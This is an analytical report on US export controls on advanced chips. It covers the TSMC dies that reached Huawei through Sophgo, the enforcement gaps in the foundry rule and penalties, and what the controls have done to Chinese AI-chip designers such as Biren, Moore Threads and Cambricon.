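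TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei after the United States tightened its rules in 2020, according to Fortune (2024). Sophgo, which has ties to the cryptocurrency-mining company Bitmain, later ordered roughly $500 million worth of wafers as if they were for its own products, according to an August 2026 letter to BIS from John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026).

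In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, opened Huawei's Ascend 910B and found a compute die that TSMC had made. The die matched Sophgo's design. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and reported the matter to the US and Taiwanese authorities. Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei.

Within weeks, in November 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ordered TSMC by letter to stop shipping Chinese customers certain AI chips made on 7-nanometer or finer processes. In January 2025, alongside the foundry rule, BIS added 16 organizations, including Sophgo, to the Entity List. Fourteen were in China and two were in Singapore.

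In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle a US investigation. The figure is based on the regulations, which allow a fine of up to twice the value of a transaction that breaks the rules (Taipei Times, 2025), so $500 million in transactions could bring a $1 billion fine.

BIS normally opens such a case with a proposed charging letter, which lists the alleged violations and gives the company 30 days to respond. No such letter to TSMC was public when the Taipei Times (2025) described the procedure in April 2025. In August 2026, Moolenaar still called the penalty "potential". No charge or settlement had been made public by early December 2026, more than two years after the teardown.

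### How many processors the dies could supply

Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, estimated that TSMC made nearly three million dies that matched Sophgo's design and probably went to Huawei, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). Gregory Allen of CSIS, citing government officials, put the number at more than two million in March 2025. Moolenaar wrote only of "millions". TSMC has not published a count.

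The larger estimate is consistent with the reported spending. A 7-nanometer wafer cost very roughly $10,000 at the time, so $500 million would have bought about 50,000 wafers. Each wafer has room for about 80 dies of the size usually reported for the Ascend 910B, around 665 mm², which makes four million dies in total. Three million working dies would mean a yield of 75 percent, which is plausible for a large die on a mature process. But this isn't independent confirmation, because Moolenaar took the $500 million from SemiAnalysis, a chip research company, and the analysts who estimate die counts and spending may be working from the same information.

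An Ascend 910B needs one of these dies and its successor, the 910C, needs two.

| Dies delivered | If all became 910Bs | If all became 910Cs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 2 million | 1 million |
| 3 million | 3 million | 1.5 million |

The real numbers would be somewhat lower because packaging ruins some dies, but they would still be large compared with what Huawei could get in China. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. A million 910Cs would take five years to make at that rate.

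The dies also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Huawei had to get elsewhere, mostly from South Korea. Moolenaar wrote in December 2025 that the evidence suggested Huawei's flagship chip came from "Taiwan and South Korea", not China (House Select Committee on China, 2025).

The $500 million order was about 0.3 percent of TSMC's combined revenue for 2023 and 2024, so the company could have done well in both years without anyone there noticing it.

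### Which control should have caught the order

Sophgo's own layout file probably needed a license. Sophgo was headquartered in China, its foundry, TSMC, was in Taiwan, and it is hard to see how a Chinese company could have designed a 7-nanometer AI chip for TSMC at that time without American software. Published estimates put the Ascend 910B at about 320 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 5,120, the same as the Shanghai company's faster chip. From November 17, 2023, that TPP alone put the chip in 3A090.a. The earliest files may have fallen outside the narrower 2022 version of 3A090.

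There is no public sign that Sophgo applied for a license. A company hiding its real customer would be unlikely to apply, because US officials would then examine the order.

But the license requirement meant TSMC could stop the order without finding out anything about Huawei. It only had to recognize that a Chinese company was ordering an AI chip above the performance threshold, and ask to see the license. Sophgo therefore had to hide both the buyer and the chip's performance, and TSMC was in a fairly good position to question the performance because it knew the die was very large and on a 7-nanometer process.

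The Entity List rule for Huawei was the broadest prohibition, since it covers any chip going into a Huawei product, however slow the chip, but it was also the least useful for detecting diversion. The rule applies when the foundry knows that Huawei is involved, and the foundry loses its most obvious way of knowing when another company orders for Huawei in its own name. A central question in the penalty inquiry is presumably whether TSMC ignored signs that it should have followed up.

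BIS's August 2022 advice to compare new layout files with old ones might have helped. TSMC had made Huawei's first Ascend 910 before the 2020 cutoff, so it had the layout of a Huawei AI processor in its archive. But the 910B is a redesign, so TSMC would probably have had to compare the circuits as well as the shapes. TSMC has not said whether it tried any such comparison.

A comparison eventually exposed the case, but it started from the finished product rather than the design file. TechInsights examined a Huawei product, and the die inside matched a design TSMC already had on file.

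TSMC argued in its annual report that its place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into who ends up using its chips (Taipei Times, 2025). This is a reasonable defense for not knowing that Huawei was the end user, but a weaker one for making the die, because TSMC could see the size of the order, the process and the customer's nationality without tracking chips after they left the factory.

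The same order would have failed under the 2025 foundry rule. A 665 mm² die on a process with 100 million transistors per square millimeter has an approximated count of about 66 billion, more than twice the limit. Sophgo also could not have become an approved designer. A future supplier to Huawei would presumably try to avoid resembling Sophgo.

### Other cases since then

Moolenaar's letter mentions that TSMC has cut ties with other firms over similar concerns. One was reportedly PowerAIR, a small Singapore company that TSMC dropped around the turn of 2025. A designer in a third country is harder to catch than Sophgo was, because the foundry has to discover a Chinese parent before it has any reason to ask for a license. Much less is publicly known about PowerAIR than about Sophgo, and no published teardown links PowerAIR to a particular Huawei product.

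Most other known diversion cases involve finished products. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (November 2026) described an investigation of Megaspeed International, a Singapore company suspected of export control violations involving semiconductors. It also noted that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence of diversion when it added license requirements for Singapore and four other countries. BIS may well be right to suspect Singapore, but without such evidence outsiders cannot compare it with, say, Japan.

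Some of the Chinese AI chips that foreign foundries made after the Sophgo case were apparently not diverted. A source cited in *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, said some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometer process until November 19, 2026. Reuters could not verify the arrangements. *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026), which summarizes a Financial Times report, explains that some Chinese companies had relied on independent packaging and testing firms to confirm that their chips were outside the controls. The Financial Times named Baidu's chip unit Kunlun and TikTok owner ByteDance as Chinese customers of Samsung.

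If those confirmations were accurate, the companies used a route that BIS had written into the rule, which is evidence of a generous exemption rather than of anyone fooling a foundry.

### The 2026 dispute over whether the foundry rule was in force

For eighteen months it was unclear how much of the foundry rule foundries had to follow, because BIS had said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which supplied the worldwide license requirement behind the presumption.

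Senator Elizabeth Warren raised this with Kessler on July 17, 2026, in a letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), where she is the senior Democrat. She argued that BIS had inadvertently removed the requirement that made the foundry rule effective, and that foundries could once again make advanced chips for unvetted intermediaries in third countries. Politico had reported in June that the Commerce Department dropped tighter guidance for chipmakers. Warren also noted that BIS had posted a set of answers on June 17 under a filename beginning with "fdd", the usual abbreviation for the foundry rule, though the answers did not address the problem. BIS later changed the filename.

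Kessler had told a House committee three days earlier that a chipmaker supplying advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company would be violating US controls. This was already true in 2023. The presumption was meant to guard against cases where the foundry does not know its customer is a front.

On August 6 Moolenaar, a Republican, asked BIS to confirm that the foundry rule remained in effect. His concern was narrower than Warren's. To the committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries were still following the rule, but he worried that one of them might decide it no longer had to, or later use the confusion as a defense. He suggested that BIS either issue guidance confirming the worldwide license requirement for foundries or write a new rule that rescinded the Diffusion Rule and re-established a separate worldwide requirement for foundries and packagers. He also asked whether BIS had found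 any diversion caused by companies not following the rule.

In April 2026, meanwhile, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) postponed the deadline for designers in friendly countries to apply for approval from April 13 to December 31. It would have had little reason to do so if it considered the rule no longer in effect. Because of the postponement, the start-up in Seoul still has authorized status without having applied, and it keeps that status for another 180 days if it applies in time.

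The November 2026 rule formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, as Moolenaar had proposed. But neither the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary nor Morrison Foerster's overview mentions a new worldwide license requirement for foundries. So it appears that a foundry can still ship without a license to a front company in Tokyo or Munich that hides its Chinese parent, even if the foundry presumes that the chip is an AI processor.

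TSMC's response goes further than the rule requires. According to The Straits Times, it has told staff to halt affected orders at 16 nanometers and below unless the customer gets a US license. Chinese designers can generally still use its 28- and 40-nanometer processes if their chips have no HBM or advanced packaging. TSMC's guidance also calls for closer checks of owners, major shareholders, packagers and shipping routes, and covers orders placed through companies in Taiwan, the United States, Europe and Japan as well as Southeast Asia. TSMC has good reason to be this careful because it still faces a possible billion-dollar penalty.

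### Packaging companies that are partly out of reach

Before Huawei could do much with the bare dies, someone had to mount them beside high-bandwidth memory and, for the 910C, join two of them in one package. A second check at this stage could catch dies that the foundry's check missed.

Wilcox (2026), in *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach*, argues that the US rules came too late for Tongfu Microelectronics, one of China's largest chip-packaging companies. In 2016 AMD sold an 85 percent stake in two packaging plants, in Suzhou and in Penang, Malaysia, to affiliates of Tongfu for about $371 million. China's state chip fund supplied roughly three-quarters of the money. The plants also received a permanent, irrevocable, royalty-free license to AMD's packaging technology, which they may use for AMD "and other customers", but only at those sites.

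Tongfu's filing for the deal names Huawei's design subsidiary HiSilicon as an important customer. Wilcox found no public record of whether Tongfu has used the AMD technology for anyone else, and Tongfu has declined to say whether the Penang plant packages Ascend chips. The filing therefore shows only that Tongfu had an opportunity to use the technology for HiSilicon. The technology was also fairly ordinary in 2016. Wilcox describes it as a foundation for today's advanced packaging, so Tongfu would have had to develop the later steps itself or get them elsewhere.

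Tongfu is not on BIS's list of approved packagers and cannot join it, because its parent is Chinese. Exclusion keeps Tongfu from vouching for chips that TSMC made, but it does very little to stop Tongfu from packaging dies for Huawei once they are in China.

The legal gap is probably narrower than the title of Wilcox's article suggests. BIS cannot take back knowledge that AMD transferred lawfully, but the foreign direct product rule for Huawei can cover what a plant makes with US-derived equipment. A plant that packages unlawfully obtained dies could also violate General Prohibition 10. A plant in Penang, with American customers and machines, has reason to worry about both rules. A plant in Suzhou has less reason to worry, and BIS has few ways to find out what it packages.

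The strongest measure, putting Tongfu on the Entity List, would hurt AMD, which bought $1.5 billion of packaging services from the joint venture in the first nine months of 2025, 25 percent more than a year earlier. Wilcox says no other supplier could take over that volume for AMD's main processors.

### Licenses, staff and penalties

BIS publishes no figures on licenses for Chinese layout files, so nobody outside the government can say how many designers, if any, have applied since October 2022 or how many got a license. BIS also has not published how many licenses foundries have requested under the 2025 rule or what it has learned from their quarterly reports.

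Warren asked for most of this in the July letter. She requested the number of applications since May 2025, their outcomes, the conditions attached to approvals, and every quarterly report and customer form that foundries had submitted. The Export Control Reform Act requires the Commerce Department to give such information to the chair or senior minority member of the responsible committee on request. The Act also restricts publication, so Congress could get the information without the public seeing it.

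BIS asked for $450 million for fiscal year 2027, according to the congressional news site Legis1, and Kessler said it needed more than 300 additional enforcement positions. In July 2026, members of Congress pressed Kessler on the apparent contradiction between asking for more resources and having added nobody to the Entity List for eight months. Critics in both parties took the freeze as a sign that trade diplomacy with Beijing came before enforcement. The freeze also limits what investigators can achieve. If they identify a front company, BIS can still send letters to individual suppliers, but it can't warn every supplier at once by listing the company.

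BIS has continued to punish past violations. *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in 'illicit' sales* (Morales, 2026) reports that the German company sold controlled goods and software to Huawei between 2020 and 2024, even though Bosch is large and well advised and Huawei is the most famous name on the Entity List. In 2023 the hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million over sales to Huawei, a case that BusinessWorld's *TSMC could face $1 billion or more fine from US probe* compares with TSMC's.

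| Company | Sales in question | Penalty | Penalty as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate | about $1.1 billion | $300 million | 27% |
| Bosch | $72 million | $36 million | 50% |
| Cadence | about $45 million | about $140 million | about 310% |

Cadence also pleaded guilty to a crime, so its case is the least comparable. At the rates for Seagate and Bosch, TSMC would pay between about $135 million and $250 million, far less than the reported $1 billion. A penalty of that size would be a minor expense for TSMC. Losing access to American equipment would be a disaster, but the United States would be very reluctant to cut off the company that makes most of its advanced chips.

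### What a single visible failure can show

Known failures such as Sophgo's order don't show how often the checks work, because front companies that gave up after TSMC's first questions are hard to count. If ten front companies had approached foundries in 2023 and the checks had stopped nine, the public would see one failure. It would also see one failure if only one company had tried and the checks had never stopped anybody.

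So the case is weak evidence of how often the checks work and better evidence of how much harm a failure can do. If the nine rejected companies had each wanted 20,000 dies, the checks would have stopped 90 percent of the attempts but only about 6 percent of the dies. One large leak can supply Huawei for years, so the success rate is a poor measure of these controls.

An outside laboratory discovered the diversion after the dies had gone into products it could buy and open. TSMC, BIS and the packagers had not found it during roughly two years of production. Dies diverted to a military computer or a closed data center might never reach a laboratory.

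Some indirect evidence suggests that the checks hinder diversion. Huawei stopped getting chips from TSMC in its own name in 2020, and it would not have needed Sophgo if the ban had been easy to ignore. An intermediary takes a cut, and the supply can end suddenly, as it did in this case. TSMC and Samsung also suspended shipments within days of the November 2026 rule, which suggests that foundries obey a clear instruction even when they lose sales. But obeying a rule about openly Chinese customers is much easier than recognizing a hidden customer, which was the problem in the Sophgo case.

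I read this as a partial failure, but I would be wrong if many other companies have got past the checks as Sophgo did, or if Sophgo got past them only because of a mistake that TSMC has since fixed.

### Records and teardowns that would help

A BIS order against TSMC like the one against Cadence would list the shipments and describe what employees knew. It would show whether Sophgo lied convincingly about the chip's performance or whether TSMC had the right information and didn't act on it. Better figures from designers would help in the first case, and heavier penalties for foundries would help in the second.

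Annual totals of license applications for layout files, with the number approved, denied and returned, would not reveal any company's secrets. A total close to zero could mean either that Chinese designers had stopped sending such files abroad or that they were sending them without applying for licenses. BIS could begin to distinguish between the two by comparing the total with the foundries' quarterly reports.

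Regular teardowns would be the most direct test. If a laboratory opened 60 newly made Chinese AI processors, chosen at random, and found no die from a foreign foundry, it could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 5 percent of them contained one. A random sample would be hard to get because many of the processors go straight into Chinese data centers. Dies that Huawei stockpiled from the Sophgo order would also keep turning up for a while. The laboratory would need TSMC and Samsung to compare its photographs with the layouts in their archives. They could do this for every new Chinese AI processor on the market without waiting for BIS to require it.

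## What the controls have done to Chinese chip design firms

Chinese chip design is growing rapidly. 北京日报's *今年国产芯片销售额预计超1.58万亿元* (2026) reports a forecast of 1.58 trillion yuan in sales for 2026, 89 percent more than in 2025. Yet Biren, a Shanghai company that some Nvidia employees once considered a serious rival, took in only 59 million yuan in the first half of 2025. A designer's results depend mostly on what it designs, whether BIS has put it on the Entity List and which foundry will make its chips.

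### Slower chips for TSMC

In August 2022 Biren presented the BR100, a data-center processor with 77 billion transistors on two dies, according to AIwire (2022). TSMC was to make it on its 7-nanometer process. BIS announced its controls that October. Jon Peddie Research's *China's Biren to feel the heat of US sanctions* reports that TSMC then stopped making Biren's chips because the company had not yet determined whether they exceeded the limits.

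The October 2022 limits covered only chips that met both a processing threshold and a data-transfer threshold. Biren's BR100 was more than three times over the processing threshold but only slightly over the data-transfer threshold, so Biren switched off one of the chip's eight links to neighboring chips. The figures come from SemiAnalysis' *How China’s Biren Is Attempting To Evade US Sanctions*, and the processing figure is calculated from Biren's advertised speed.

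| BR100 | Before | After | October 2022 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active links to other Biren chips | 8 | 7 | none |
| Transfer rate of those links | 512 GB/s | 448 GB/s | none |
| Transfer rate including the link to the host computer | 640 GB/s | 576 GB/s | 600 GB/s |
| TPP | 16,384 | 16,384 | 4,800 |

SemiAnalysis doubted that this made the chip legal. The two dies inside the package exchange data at 896 GB/s, and it was unclear whether that counted toward the rule's transfer limit. BIS also had no way to check that the eighth link would stay off. Biren's smaller, single-die BR104 was below the limit without any changes, but a Chinese packaging company could have taken BR104s apart and joined the dies in pairs to make BR100s.

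Biren laid off staff after TSMC halted supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Largest GPU Developer Slashes Headcount Due to U.S. Sanctions*. In October 2023 BIS dropped the transfer rate from the test for whether a chip is controlled under export classification 3A090. Biren would then have had to cut the processing speed of a chip the size of its BR100 by about 85 percent to avoid 3A090 altogether.

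Other firms did slow their chips. Reuters reported in June 2024 that two more Shanghai designers, MetaX and Enflame, had sent TSMC designs for less powerful processors in late 2023. MetaX had a slower chip, the C280, to sell when its C500 ran out. This was roughly what BIS intended, since the companies could still use TSMC and China got weaker chips. Slowing a chip to comply became much harder in January 2025, when foundries had to start presuming that a large die was a controlled chip, whatever speed the designer reported.

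### Biren and Moore Threads on the Entity List

A company on the Entity List can't avoid the license requirement by slowing its chips down. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List Additions* (2023) added the AI-chip designers Biren and Moore Threads, along with their subsidiaries, in October 2023. Biren's entries carry footnote 4, so TSMC would need a license to supply it with even a simple chip.

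| Revenue, million yuan | Biren | Moore Threads |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.5 | 46 |
| 2023 | 62 | 124 |
| 2024 | 337 | 438 |
| 2025 | 59 (January to June) | 785 (January to September) |

The Moore Threads figures come from TrendForce and, for 2022, from Caixin's *Chinese Chipmaker Moore Threads Gets Fast-Track Approval to $1.1 Billion IPO* (2025). Sales at both companies grew quickly in 2024, the first full year after the listing. This doesn't show that the listing was harmless, because their sales started from almost nothing and some of the chips they sold may have come from a foreign foundry before October 2023.

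The damage is easier to see in Biren's research budget, which fell from 1,018 million yuan in 2022 to 827 million in 2024, while the company was supposed to be catching up with Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *Biren kicks off Hong Kong IPO* links a 108.7 million yuan write-off on certain assets in 2023 to Biren's addition to the US Entity List. The write-off was a small part of the 1.74 billion yuan that Biren lost that year.

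A listed company may keep using software it already had, so Tom's Hardware's *Blacklisted Chinese AI GPU champ Biren preps for IPO at $2.19B valuation* overstates the effect when it argues that the listing also stops Biren from developing new products unless design-software vendors get a license to supply it. By December 2025 Biren said it had replaced the inputs it lost with Chinese products or its own work, and it was developing its next generation of chips. It is unclear whether the replacements are as good.

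Government money covered part of Biren's shortfall. Investors backed by the Guangzhou government put 2 billion yuan into the company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Blacklisted Chinese GPU developer secures $280 million in funding*. Reuters' *China AI chip firm Biren raises new funds, plans Hong Kong IPO* (2025) describes a further round of 1.5 billion yuan, led mainly by state-linked investors. Together the two rounds came to almost nine times Biren's total revenue from 2022 to 2024.

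### What a Chinese foundry costs

A designer that loses access to TSMC has to redo its physical layout for a Chinese foundry, usually SMIC. Bamboo Works' *Moore Threads files for IPO* notes that Moore Threads admits it had to find domestic substitutes but doesn't name its foundry. According to Tom's Hardware, SMIC probably makes Biren's current chips, though Biren hasn't confirmed it.

The move to SMIC did Biren little harm at first, because the BR100 was a 7-nanometer design and SMIC has a 7-nanometer process. The disadvantage grows with each new generation. TSMC began mass production at 3 nanometers in 2022 and at 2 nanometers in late 2025. SMIC has since made a phone processor for Huawei on an improved process, but in December 2025 the teardown company TechInsights judged that process less dense than TSMC's or Samsung's 5-nanometer processes. In November 2025 McGuire estimated that the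 best American AI chips were five times better than China's best.

The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield on Huawei's newest AI chips, meaning the share that work, was close to 40 percent, up from about 20 percent a year earlier. Designers pay for the whole wafer regardless of yield. If a wafer has room for 80 large dies, a 40 percent yield gives 32 good ones, while a 75 percent yield, which is plausible for TSMC's 7-nanometer process, gives 60.

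Designers can salvage some faulty dies by switching off the broken parts. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found that Huawei's Ascend 910B has fewer active cores than the original 910, and suggests that the likely reason is poor yields or limited capacity at SMIC. It also found that only 75 percent of the theoretical maximum performance gain came from better hardware. But TSMC also made some of the 910B's dies, so the lower core count may not reflect problems at SMIC.

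Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, well above Kessler's maximum of 200,000. Kessler's estimate may have been too low. Huawei could also draw on the dies TSMC had made for Sophgo, so its output overstates what Chinese factories can produce. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) points to those stockpiled dies and identifies high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the bottleneck.

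Smaller designers have to compete with Huawei for SMIC's production capacity. By December 2025 Biren had binding orders worth 822 million yuan, more than twice its revenue in its best year, but it needed to get enough chips made to fill them.

### Xiaomi and the ordinary customers of TSMC

On May 22, 2025, the phone maker Xiaomi launched the XRING O1, a phone processor that TSMC makes on a 3-nanometer process. It has 19 billion transistors on a die of about 109 mm². Xiaomi said it had spent more than 13.5 billion yuan on the project over about four years.

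The chip is far outside 3A090. Xiaomi says its AI engine performs 44 trillion operations a second, a TPP of about 350 if those are 8-bit operations. The layout file therefore needed no license. The foundry presumption did apply, but the US formula gives about 22 billion transistors if the process fits 200 million per square millimeter, so an attestation could remove the presumption. On a 7-nanometer process with half that density, 19 billion transistors would need at least 190 mm², an expensive size for a phone chip.

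Other customers had more trouble when the foundry rule took effect on January 31, 2025. Chinese trade media reported in early February that TSMC was holding back chips made at 16 nanometers and below unless a packager on the US list handled them and TSMC had paperwork proving it. Designers that used other packagers had to move their orders. Those with no existing relationship with an approved packager had the most difficulty, because a new packager normally has to test its process on a chip before starting volume production. Even chips unrelated to AI were delivered late.

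Chinese customers as a group kept buying from TSMC, however. Their share of its revenue fell from about 20 percent in 2019 to 10 percent in 2021, after Huawei was cut off. It was 11 percent in 2024 and between 7 and 9 percent in each quarter of 2025. The 2025 decline came mainly from growth in TSMC's total revenue, which rose by more than a third, mostly because of orders for American AI chips such as Nvidia's. Chinese customers spent roughly $10 billion at TSMC in both 2024 and 2025.

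The November 2026 rule may change this, because TSMC apparently now needs a license to send Xiaomi a phone processor like the XRING O1. Xiaomi did nothing to prompt the requirement, and its chip is no closer to the AI thresholds than it was in 2025.

### A boom driven largely by memory prices

Wei Shaojun, who heads the design branch of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, publishes a forecast of the industry's size each year before the year has ended.

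| Year | Design firms | Sales, billion yuan | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3,243 | 535 | 17% |
| 2023 | 3,451 | 577 | 8% |
| 2024 | 3,626 | 646 | 12% |
| 2025 | 3,901 | 836 | 29% |
| 2026 | 4,324 | 1,583 | 89% |

The number of firms has risen every year since the controls began, but it is a poor measure of strength. In June 2026 Wei said that 87 percent of the roughly 3,900 firms had fewer than 100 employees, according to 证券时报. He expects only 947 companies to sell more than 100 million yuan of chips in 2026.

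Most of these firms have never designed a chip near the AI thresholds, so the sales figures are little help in judging the effect of the controls. Results from 37 listed designers, which Xinhua published in August 2026, are better evidence of what is behind the growth. Their combined revenue rose 76 percent to 127 billion yuan in the first half of the year.

| Company | Main business | Revenue, billion yuan | Growth | Share of the group's increase |
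|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longsys | Memory products | 24.1 | 136% | 25% |
| GigaDevice | Memory chips | 11.6 | 179% | 13% |
| Hygon | Server and AI processors | 9.1 | 67% | 7% |
| Cambricon | AI processors | 6.0 | 108% | 6% |
| Bestechnic | Earphone chips | 1.4 | −30% | none |

The last column is calculated from the published growth rates. The two memory companies account for almost two-fifths of the increase, about three times as much as Hygon and Cambricon together. Memory prices had recovered from a slump in 2025, and AI servers everywhere needed more memory. Both would have helped Chinese memory companies even without US controls on layout files.

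Chinese AI chip designers are still doing well. Cambricon made a profit of 2.3 billion yuan on sales of 6 billion yuan, even though BIS had put it on the Entity List in December 2022. Hygon is also on the list.

Investors have been enthusiastic about Chinese chip designers. Moore Threads raised 8 billion yuan in Shanghai, and its shares rose more than 400 percent on their first day in December 2025 (The Standard, *China AI chip firm Biren to launch Hong Kong IPO*). A month later Biren raised $717 million in Hong Kong, and its shares rose 76 percent on their first day (Fortune, *AI chip designer Biren's shares surge 76% on debut in Hong Kong*, 2026). These prices reflect hopes for future sales. Moore Threads expected to become profitable in 2027 at the earliest, and by August 2026 it wanted to raise more money in Hong Kong. Caixin's *Moore Threads Plans Hong Kong Listing to Fuel AI Chip Push*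 (2026) links the plan to competition among designers for supply.

### Did the controls create a captive market?

Many investors believe that the controls have helped these companies, because Chinese customers who can't buy Nvidia's best processors have to buy something else. Jon Peddie Research's *Chinese GPU IPOs* describes the bans on Nvidia chips as a market opportunity for Chinese products, and reports that Moore Threads says export controls are speeding up the move to domestic alternatives. A company about to sell shares has a strong incentive to say so, but Cambricon's profits also suggest that the controls have helped.

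The Chinese market opened up properly to domestic designers only in 2025, three years after the United States first restricted Nvidia's best chips. In 2024 Nvidia still had about 76 percent of the market by revenue, because it sold slower versions that complied with the rules. Huawei had about 18 percent, and no other company had more than 1 percent. The market opened after the US government restricted the H20, the strongest chip that Nvidia could still sell in China. Washington soon relented, but Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's products. So Beijing also protected its designers' market, and might have done so without the US controls.

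The benefits have also been uneven, because a captive market is worth most to companies that can get chips made, which favors Huawei and Cambricon over Biren. Chinese designers lack Nvidia's software, and *China's IC design boom nears CNY1 trillion* (Li, 2026) lists computing architecture, senior engineers and control over the software ecosystem among the industry's main weaknesses. Restrictions on Nvidia's chips give customers a reason to rewrite their programs for Chinese processors, which they would otherwise put off, and this may be the most lasting help the controls have given Chinese designers.

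The captive market comes from limits on imported chips, not from the layout-file requirement, which makes it harder for Chinese companies to supply that market.

### How much the layout-file requirement adds

Several US and Chinese policies have affected the same AI-chip designers at the same time.

| Policy | Main effect on a Chinese AI-chip designer |
|---|---|
| License for layout files | Blocks foreign foundries for advanced chips |
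| License for finished chips | Blocks delivery of the same chips to China |
| Entity List with footnote 4 | Blocks foreign foundries for all chips, and new copies of US software |
| Equipment controls | Limit SMIC's processes and output |
| Memory controls | Limit the supply of HBM |
| Limits on imported AI chips | Remove competitors |
| Chinese subsidies and purchasing | Pay for losses and raise demand |

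The first two rows overlap almost completely for a company that sells only in China, as Biren did. Without BIS's layout-file requirement, TSMC could have made the BR100 but couldn't have delivered it, so Biren would have been no better off.

The layout-file requirement matters by itself when a Chinese company designs an AI chip, has it made in Taiwan and sells it to a foreign customer outside China. No documented case fits that description. The requirement may still have had some effect, because it gives a foundry a legal reason to refuse at the start instead of after making the wafers. It probably also discouraged a few projects that nobody outside the companies heard about. But I'd guess its separate effect on Chinese designers' sales has been close to zero.

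The limits on factories now seem to matter much more than the limits on design. Designers compete for capacity on SMIC's 7-nanometer lines, which would have room to spare if a shortage of good designs were holding China back. Huawei also doesn't have enough memory to go with its dies. McGuire argues that the equipment controls have left SMIC with worse technology than it would have had with free access to foreign machines. He says Dutch and Japanese companies still help maintain SMIC's machines, so tighter controls on maintenance could hurt Chinese designers more than any new rule about their files.

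These limits depend on each other, though. SMIC's shortage matters so much to Biren because Biren can't go to TSMC. If BIS lifted only the equipment controls, Chinese designers would benefit slowly, as SMIC installed new machines. If it lifted all restrictions on foreign foundries, they could benefit within a year or two, if they could also get HBM.

### Evidence that could isolate the effect

Foundries such as TSMC and Samsung have the most useful data, because they know the performance, die area and intended customers of the designs Chinese companies brought them before and after October 2022. A cluster of later designs just below a TPP of 4,800 would show how many companies had slowed their chips down. But the data would not separate the effect of the layout-file requirement from that of the license requirement for finished chips, because both use the same thresholds.

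To isolate the effect of the layout-file requirement, a researcher would need data on Chinese chip designs meant for customers outside China. Suppose foundries received 20 inquiries a year about making such chips before the rule and two a year afterwards, while inquiries from similar Taiwanese designers held steady. The requirement would then be the most likely explanation. If foundries received hardly any such inquiries before the rule, there would have been few orders for it to block.

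Comparing companies on the Entity List with unlisted ones would help measure the list's effect. For example, MetaX could still send designs to TSMC in late 2023, when Biren and Moore Threads could not. A fair comparison would need each company's deliveries by foundry and date, to exclude chips stockpiled before the listing. It would also have to account for the possibility that BIS listed the most promising companies first.

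The November 2026 rule makes it easier to isolate the effect of the foundry checks, because the checks now restrict Xiaomi's phone processors while the layout-file requirement still doesn't apply to those chips. Comparing TSMC's 2027 wafer orders for Chinese phone chips with its orders for similar chips from Taiwanese designers should show how much the checks hurt ordinary Chinese companies. Annual sales figures would show this later and less clearly, because many of these companies will have chips in stock.
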